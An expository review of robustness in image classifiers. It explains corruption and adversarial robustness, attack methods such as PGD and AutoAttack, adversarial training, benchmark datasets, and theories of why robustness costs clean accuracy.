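# General robustness, adversarial robustness and their cost in accuracy and computation

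## Two kinds of robustness and how each is measured

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "frog" or "submarine". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn by adjusting a very large number of internal values (parameters) until their answers fit a collection of labelled examples. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a trained network labels correctly. Robustness is how well the network maintains that accuracy when the pictures change.

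General robustness concerns changes to a network's inputs that nobody intends as harm, such as camera shake, fog, or photographs from a different source than the training examples. It consists of corruption robustness, which is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur or a similar process, and robustness to natural distribution shift, which is accuracy on real, unretouched images collected differently from the training data. Adversarial robustness is resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong.

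Two claims recur in the research. One is that general and adversarial robustness improve together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, wrote that "improving adversarial robustness should go hand in hand with improving performance" on more general and realistic corruptions. An overview, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), treats adversarial robustness as a usable proxy for robustness to distribution shifts in general. The other claim is that robustness reduces accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 attack-resistant networks with ordinary ones and found that the resistant ones label fewer clean images correctly on average. If both claims hold, a developer who makes a network adversarially robust loses some accuracy but also gains general robustness, which makes the loss easier to accept.

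*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) starts from earlier evidence that training a network against adversarial attacks can make it perform worse under some distribution shifts, then works out conditions under which such training helps.

### The error set

Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness using the error set E, which contains every possible input that the classifier gets wrong. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Each possible picture is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and E is a region of that space. The definition assumes that corruption doesn't change the right answer, so a noisy picture of a frog should still be classified as a frog.

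Write p for the distribution of clean images and q for the distribution of images after some corruption, such as random noise. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness} = P_{x \sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = P_{x \sim p}\,[\,d(x, E) > \varepsilon\,]$$

The upper formula is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls in the error set's complement. In the lower formula, d(x, E) is the distance from a clean image to the nearest error, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. So corruption robustness measures the volume of the error set (weighted by where the corruption tends to send images), and adversarial robustness measures the set's distance from clean images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes the same distinction between average-case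 and worst-case performance.

The volume of a network's errors and their distance from clean images can, by definition, vary independently. Suppose the errors form a web of very thin threads that passes close to every clean image. Random noise almost never lands on a thread, so corruption robustness is close to perfect, yet an attacker can always reach one. Or suppose the errors fill one big region far from every clean image, and heavy fog moves images into it. That network fails in fog, but an attacker with a small budget can't make it fail. Whether real networks resemble either case is an empirical question. Ford and colleagues argue that they mostly don't, and that errors lie about as close to clean images as one would expect from error rates in noise.

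### Budgets and attacks

Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, an attacker may change a pixel's red value from 120 to anything between 112 and 128, and may change all 3,072 values in the image by up to 8 on the original scale at once.

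The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget here is 0.5. An attacker can use all of it by moving one value about 127 steps out of 255, or by moving every value a little over 2 steps. The ℓ∞ budget allows every value to move 8 steps, which gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Robust accuracies under the two norms therefore aren't comparable without a conversion. Wang and colleagues convert the ℓ∞ budget by multiplying it by the square root of the number of dimensions, which turns 8/255 into 1.74.

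These budgets are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted them from earlier work (with 4/255 for the larger ImageNet pictures) for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks, because changes that small should leave the true label intact. They call resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The budgets do not cover attacks that rotate the picture or shift its colours.

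Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the network still gets right. The result is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors, and a weak attack makes any network appear robust.

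The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker knows the network completely and begins at the clean image or at a random point within the budget. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) with respect to the image, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect the loss. Every value then moves a small distance α in the harmful direction, and a projection Π pulls the picture back inside the budget if it has strayed out. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, one step is

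$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. A single step of full size ε is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. They found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate robustness figure.

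Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded 10%. Older robustness figures based on PGD alone may therefore be too high.

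The same attack also serves as a training method. Adversarial training, in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that gives the highest loss, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. Because each update changes the network, the attack must run again after each one. A standard model is a network trained without this or any other step meant to make it robust.

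### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, with about 24 times as many training images and roughly 100 times as many pixels per image. Researchers usually measure clean accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C, to measure robustness to corruptions. ImageNet-C applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. RobustBench averages accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich prefer the mean corruption error. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet,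 an early and influential network. They then average the 15 ratios and express the result as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and the compression itself can lower a network's score. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images. It scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when they applied the noise in memory, but 10% on the downloadable version of the same test. Scores from papers that applied the noise in memory therefore aren't comparable with scores from papers that used the published files.

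Measuring robustness to natural shifts requires new photographs. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new images from the same source as CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% across a broad range of networks. They repeated this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and found a drop of 11% to 14%. Other groups changed the images more drastically. The descriptions of the ImageNet sets below follow Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*.

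| Test set | Size | How it differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 images | New images from CIFAR-10's original source |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 images | New photographs, gathered by ImageNet's original procedure |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 images | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images | Art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes |
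| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 images | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 200 classes | Photographs that one particular network got wrong |

ImageNet-A has elements of both kinds of robustness test. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected real photographs and kept the ones that existing networks misclassified. DenseNet-121, a respectable network of the time, gets about 2% of them right. They selected the photographs to make networks fail but did not alter them, so ImageNet-A counts as a natural shift.

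### Separating robustness from plain accuracy

A network that is better at recognising objects will usually do better on hard pictures too, so a lower error on corrupted images does not necessarily mean that the network is more robust. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but its error on clean images is also far lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much each network deteriorates from its own clean error and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

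Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with this by asking how much better a network does than its clean accuracy would predict. They call the answer effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The prediction β comes from a line fitted to the scores of many standard models.

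Recht and colleagues predict accuracy on ImageNetV2 as 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points. ResNet-152, a standard model, scores 78.3% on the original images. The formula predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the network gets 67.0%, so its effective robustness is about zero. Suppose network A scores 76% on the old images and 67% on the new, and network B scores 80% and 68%. The formula predicts 64.2% for A and 68.6% for B on the new images. A therefore has an effective robustness of +2.8 points and B of −0.6, even though B is more accurate on both sets.

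Effective robustness can be positive even when a method makes a network less accurate on the shifted set. Suppose a robustness method lowers a network's accuracy from 76% to 60% on the standard test set and from 64% to 50% on the shifted set. For a network with 60% standard accuracy, the line predicts 46.4% on the shifted set, so effective robustness is +3.6 points despite the 14-point drop on that set. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set, and want both numbers to be positive.

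They fit β after a logit transformation, ln(x/(1−x)), because a straight line fitted to the raw accuracies would eventually pass 100%. The result also depends on the choice of standard test set. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC networks appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet networks did when a YFCC test set was used instead. Effective robustness is therefore safest for comparing networks with the same training data.

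Clean accuracy similarly complicates studies that look for correlations across many networks. Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient does the same using ranks instead of values, so it also captures a relationship that rises steadily along a curve. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line accounts for.

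High values of any of these can mislead. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy under shift against clean accuracy for large sets of CIFAR-10 networks, on a transformed scale much like the logit. The R² was 0.995 for the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1 and 0.990 for artificial fog. Because both accuracies follow clean accuracy so closely, they must also follow each other almost perfectly, even if training on fog did nothing for new photographs. The fit was much looser for Gaussian noise, so accuracy in noise carries information that clean accuracy doesn't. The link with clean accuracy may also hide a real benefit of adversarial training, which tends to lower clean accuracy and so pulls down a network's scores on other tests.

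### Three costs

The loss of clean accuracy is the most studied cost. It is the difference in clean accuracy between a robust network and a standard one, so its size depends on which standard model is chosen for comparison. Bunzel gets quite different figures with the best standard model on record than with one that has the same architecture as the robust network.

Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update, so running a ten-step attack within every update multiplies the work by roughly eleven.

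Robustness also requires more inference compute, the computation a model uses on each input after training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, and a bigger network uses more computation every time it runs. Some defences add further computation by solving an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues exclude these from RobustBench because standard attacks can't test them reliably, so the leaderboard provides no evidence of how much this extra computation improves robustness.

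Language models need some different measures. An attacker can rewrite a whole request, so a limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent, and researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a wrong or forbidden output. Inference compute includes any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Lost accuracy can take the form of over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request.

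## How errors in random noise relate to adversarial examples

The volume of a network's error set and its distance from clean images can in principle vary independently. But if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the error rate in random noise determines the exact distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues start from this flat, or linear, case and then measure how closely trained networks follow it.

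### The linear case

Suppose we add Gaussian noise to a clean image x₀ that the classifier gets right. Each colour value moves by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the colour values, with fixed weights, to a threshold, so its decision boundary is a flat plane. Its error set is everything on the far side of the plane, a half-space. Let d be the shortest distance from x₀ to the plane.

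Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, since movement parallel to the plane brings an image no closer to it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. An error occurs when it exceeds d. If Z is a standard bell-curve variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z falls below t, the error rate μ is

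$$\mu = P(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

and solving for d gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

In Ford and colleagues' example, the classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the clean one. The classifier therefore withstands 99% of random changes of length 5.54, but has an error more than 20 times closer, well inside the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

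The gap comes from the number of dimensions, n. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n squared movements that average σ² each, so a typical length is σ√n. The formula for d doesn't contain n. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, but the error is 0.23 away in both cases. Nearly all the length of a random change lies in directions that don't affect the answer, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does.

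Larger images widen the gap. *The Robustness Problem*, a set of slides by Ford's co-author Gilmer, gives an example at the scale of ImageNet. A 1% error rate on random changes of length 79 implies an adversarial example at length 0.5, about 160 times closer.

### A bound for error sets of any shape

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so a general argument needs a result that holds for any error set, such as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits the inequality's first proof to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. The inequality resembles the older fact that, of all plots of land with a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. In the Gaussian version, of all sets that a noisy image lands in with a given probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by ε on all sides.

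Write q for the distribution of noisy copies of x₀. For any error set E with error rate μ under q,

$$P_{x \sim q}[\,d(x,E) \le \varepsilon\,] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\right).$$

Now let ε be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error, written ε*. The left side becomes one half, and Φ⁻¹(½) is zero, so for error rates below one half

$$\varepsilon^{*} \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

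The right side is the distance found in the linear case. Among all classifiers with the same error rate in noise, the typical noisy image is farthest from an error when the error set is a half-space. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture or training.

The inequality also sets a maximum error rate for a given distance to the nearest error. For the median noisy image at σ = 0.1 to be at least 0.5 from any error, Φ⁻¹(μ) can't exceed −5, so the error rate μ can't exceed Φ(−5), which is about 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise of this scale. For about 40% of test images, it still misclassified at least 0.1% of noisy copies, which caps the median distance to the nearest error for those images at 0.31.

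This theorem concerns distances from noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. The clean image is at the centre of its cloud of noisy copies, but almost none of the copies are near it. A classifier could be right about every image within 5.71 of the clean image x₀ and wrong about every image farther away. The lengths of the noise cluster so tightly around 5.54 that this classifier would misclassify only about 1% of noisy copies. A typical copy would be about 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's cap of 0.23, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error. The theorem doesn't rule this classifier out, so the claim that noise errors imply adversarial examples near clean images has to be supported by measurements.

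Proving a similar bound for clean images would require knowing their exact distribution, which nobody knows for photographs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoids this problem by using synthetic points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. For these points, the ordinary test error sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error, and trained networks come close to that limit.

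### How closely trained networks follow the linear prediction

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. For a linear classifier, the distance to this error would be 2.33 times the noise scale. They tested three CIFAR-10 models (one standard, one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially) and ImageNet Inception v3 networks trained with and without noise. Most test points lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

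The true distances may be shorter than the measured ones, because PGD can miss the nearest error and the search covered only distances up to 1. Shorter distances would still mean that noise errors are associated with nearby adversarial examples, but they would weaken Ford and colleagues' further claim that these examples are no closer than expected from the noise errors.

The fit can be rough for single images. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the indri errors filled a half-space at that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri", so the poodle rate did not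 indicate how close the nearest error of any class was. For a CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues give a predicted distance of 0.081 and a measured one of 0.159, but their stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 would give a prediction of 0.11.

Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric bound by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and taking the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum that the bound allows. If those distances are accurate, a network can move errors much farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to this reduction in errors.

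*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had earlier tested the flat-boundary picture with partly random attacks, in which the attacker chooses the worst change within m randomly selected directions out of n. With m = 1 the direction is entirely random, and with m = n the attack is an ordinary, unrestricted one. If the boundary is flat, the smallest successful change should be √(n/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, so an attacker limited to one hundredth of the directions should need a change ten times as long. The table gives the measured length for an attacker with that limit divided by the predicted length, averaged over 1,000 images per network.

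| Network and dataset | Measured ÷ predicted length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.04 | 0.08 |

The averages are all close to 1, and the spread is much smaller on ImageNet than on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Even after a tenfold increase, the change may still be too small to see, so a network that is vulnerable to attacks is also vulnerable to noise with a slight adversarial component.

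Fawzi and colleagues proved that the relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The permitted curvature is proportional to m/n, so the condition is hardest to meet for purely random noise. Measuring the full curvature is difficult in so many dimensions, so they examined two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead. In these slices, the boundary looked nearly flat except where the regions of several classes meet. Curvature estimates from one set of slices met the condition when m was about a thousandth of n.

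In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the result to other kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. They assumed that near the closest error the boundary fits between two parallel planes. Their estimates for uniform noise matched the behaviour of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. They then added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 images. The theory predicted that the noise needed to cause errors would be between ½√n and 2√n times the distance to the boundary. Most images fell roughly in that range, but some with many white pixels withstood noise above the upper limit. They suggest that this is because the prediction assumes the white pixels are randomly oriented relative to the boundary, which isn't the case when those pixels belong to the background, as they often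 do.

### Low noise error without adversarial robustness

For a given error rate in noise, the isoperimetric inequality sets a maximum distance from a clean image to the nearest error but no minimum, so very thin error regions could still lie close to the image.

Suppose a network's only errors near x₀ form a flat sheet 0.05 away and 0.00001 thick. At σ = 0.1, about 35 in a million noisy copies of x₀ land in the sheet. The half-space formula would give a distance of 0.40 for this error rate, yet an attacker needs a change of only 0.05. The median distance from a noisy copy to the sheet is also small, about 0.08. Testing on random noise can therefore reveal that a network is vulnerable to small changes but can't rule it out.

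Low error in noise does give a guarantee for a different classifier built from the original network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, label an image by running the network on many noisy copies of it and returning the most common answer. With two classes, if the network classifies a fraction p of the copies correctly, no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority answer. For p = 99% and σ = 0.1 that radius is 0.23, the same as in the linear case, because the worst case is again a network with a flat boundary. The thin sheet doesn't change the label here, because only a few of the noisy copies land in it.

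This guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and the original network still has an error at 0.05. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a smoothed classifier with a clean accuracy of 67% and guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test images against any change of ℓ2 length below 0.5. Because the vote uses a finite number of copies, each guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still builds on this construction.

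### Adversarial robustness without low noise error

Ford and colleagues recommend checking proposed defences by measuring their accuracy in noise, which takes little computation. They tested several published ImageNet defences that had appeared to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks follow. None of these improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the check would have revealed their weakness.

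The same check would wrongly reject the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. It resists small ℓ∞ attacks, but Ford and colleagues found that it copes with most kinds of noise worse than an ordinarily trained network does:

| Test on MNIST | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
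| Pepper noise, rate 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to 100 main directions of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth distortions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can learn to treat every pixel below some threshold as black and every pixel above it as white. This network appears to do so. If an attacker may change each pixel only slightly, a black pixel stays below the threshold and the change has no effect. Gaussian noise has no such limit. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while noise with σ = 0.3 changes about a third of the pixels by more than that. When a pixel crosses the threshold, the network treats it as the opposite color.

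The network classifies images correctly inside a box around each clean image but makes many errors just outside it. The linear formula fails here because it assumes a flat boundary, and a boundary wrapped around a box is far from flat. This exception doesn't undermine the measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because those images contain many intermediate shades, which makes thresholding much less useful. But it shows that training against one kind of bounded change can produce a network with little resistance to other kinds.

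*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* explains when adversarial robustness provides a lower bound on noise robustness. If no change within a given set can fool a network, then no random change from that set can either. This alone covers very little noise. On CIFAR-10, resistance to every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 covers typical Gaussian noise only up to a standard deviation of about 0.009, or 2.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A theorem by Fawzi and colleagues gives a more useful bound. Where the decision boundary has low curvature, the random change needed to fool the network is about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one, where n is the number of input dimensions. Moving the boundary away from an image then also increases the noise that the network can withstand there. This bound doesn't apply to the MNIST network because its boundary doesn't meet the curvature condition.

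According to the review, the relation can also be read in the opposite causal direction, as Ford and colleagues do when they treat adversarial examples as a consequence of imperfect performance in noise. The formula can't be used to choose between the two readings, because with a flat boundary a single distance d determines both the error rate in noise and how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Any method that changes one must therefore change the other.

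### Corruptions outside the argument

These results depend on noise that spreads evenly over very many directions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) generalises the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian noise with unequal spread. For straight-line distance, it replaces σ with the standard deviation in the direction where the noise varies most. The bound is much weaker when the noise is concentrated in a few directions, so errors in the noise are much weaker evidence of errors nearby. If noise of length 5.54 were spread over 100 directions instead of 3,072, its standard deviation in each would be 0.55, and a 1% error rate would cap the median distance to the nearest error at 1.29 instead of 0.23.

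Fog and reduced contrast fit the assumptions even less well. Lowering the contrast moves all the colour values towards a common level in a fixed way, producing a single image that is often far from the original. Fog adds a pale layer that varies smoothly across the picture. Whether a network copes with either corruption depends on the few directions in which it moves the image, and the distance to the nearest error in some other direction does not predict this. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made performance worse on these corruptions. Accuracy on the most severe contrast reduction in CIFAR-10 fell from 86% to 55%.

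Gilmer attributes these results to the scale of the detail that networks rely on. Random noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so training on noise or on adversarial examples pushes a network towards relying on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. This explanation is incomplete, because when Gilmer's group trained a network on random noise designed to resemble fog, the network performed worse in actual fog.

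Changes of background, viewpoint or artistic style have even less in common with Gaussian noise. A sketch and a photograph of a dog differ in almost every pixel, and no known formula describes the range of sketches that could correspond to one photograph. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* argues that most common corruptions also lack a mathematical description of the plausible changes, so nobody can construct the worst-case attack that would give a lower bound. The paper suggests that this mismatch may explain why networks trained to resist small ℓp changes do poorly on some natural distribution shifts.

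## Theories of why robustness lowers accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about why. The loss could shrink or disappear if it comes from a shortage of examples, the training method or networks that are too simple. If it comes from the images themselves, neither more data nor better training will remove it. Each explanation has a mathematical example in which it holds, so much of the dispute is about which example resembles real images.

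### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, place the cause in the data. Their example is an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred slightly to the correct side of zero:

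$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time, because the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and its mean is 0.03 from zero. If p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives only 95% accuracy, so a classifier trained purely for accuracy will use the weak features.

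An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can move every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. This shifts the centre of each weak feature's distribution from 0.03 to −0.03, and their average now gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because its two values are 2 apart.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

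$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η. The reason is that after the attack the weak features have exactly the distribution that they would have in the other class. An attacked input with a correct strong feature and reversed weak features therefore can't be told apart from a clean input of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, which is correct for only one of them.

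If p = 0.95 and clean accuracy is 99%, then δ = 0.01. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 1% error can fail on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. Under attack, 95% of inputs have a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones. The classifier again follows the weak features in at least four fifths of these, so it gets at most a fifth right, which is 19% of all inputs. The remaining 5% of attacked inputs can't raise this limit, because a classifier that gets them right must make errors on the most common kind of clean input. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

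The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier's form or the amount of training data, so in this task neither a larger network nor more examples would help. The training method only determines whether a classifier favors clean or robust accuracy. For a common type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

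Linear classifiers for MNIST digits showed a similar pattern. Standard training gave some weight even to features barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. Standard training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker features back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

One objection is that people recognise objects accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so an accurate and robust classifier for photographs must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from brittle features, and robust training would remove that part by making those features unusable.

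### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's failures under attack into two kinds. Natural error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a change within the budget can reverse the answer. The robust error is their sum:

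$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

This equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off, since a better classifier might reduce both terms. A trade-off arises when reducing the boundary error increases the natural error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into intervals of width ε and label them alternately negative and positive. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

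| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every number lies within 0.1 of a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker can always defeat the first classifier, for example by moving 0.33 (positive) to 0.29 (negative). The attacker cannot change the second classifier's output because it has no boundary to cross.

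However, the attack in this example also changes the correct answer. The number 0.29 is negative, and the first classifier counts as wrong only because robust error uses the label of the original input. The trade-off exists because the budget is as wide as the stripes. For images, researchers choose budgets that should leave the correct answer unchanged, although some attacked images no longer fit their labels.

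Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design a training method, TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term measures how poorly the network's output f(x) for a clean image fits the label y. The second measures how much an attacker can change that output within the budget, and it doesn't use the label. Reducing the second term pushes the decision boundary away from the images. PGD searches for the worst x′, starting from the clean image plus a little noise, because at the clean image itself the two outputs are identical and the second term's gradient is zero.

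The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. In the striped example, a weight near zero gives the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large weight gives the one that always outputs "positive". Mądry and colleagues use a loss with only one term, so it has no such weight.

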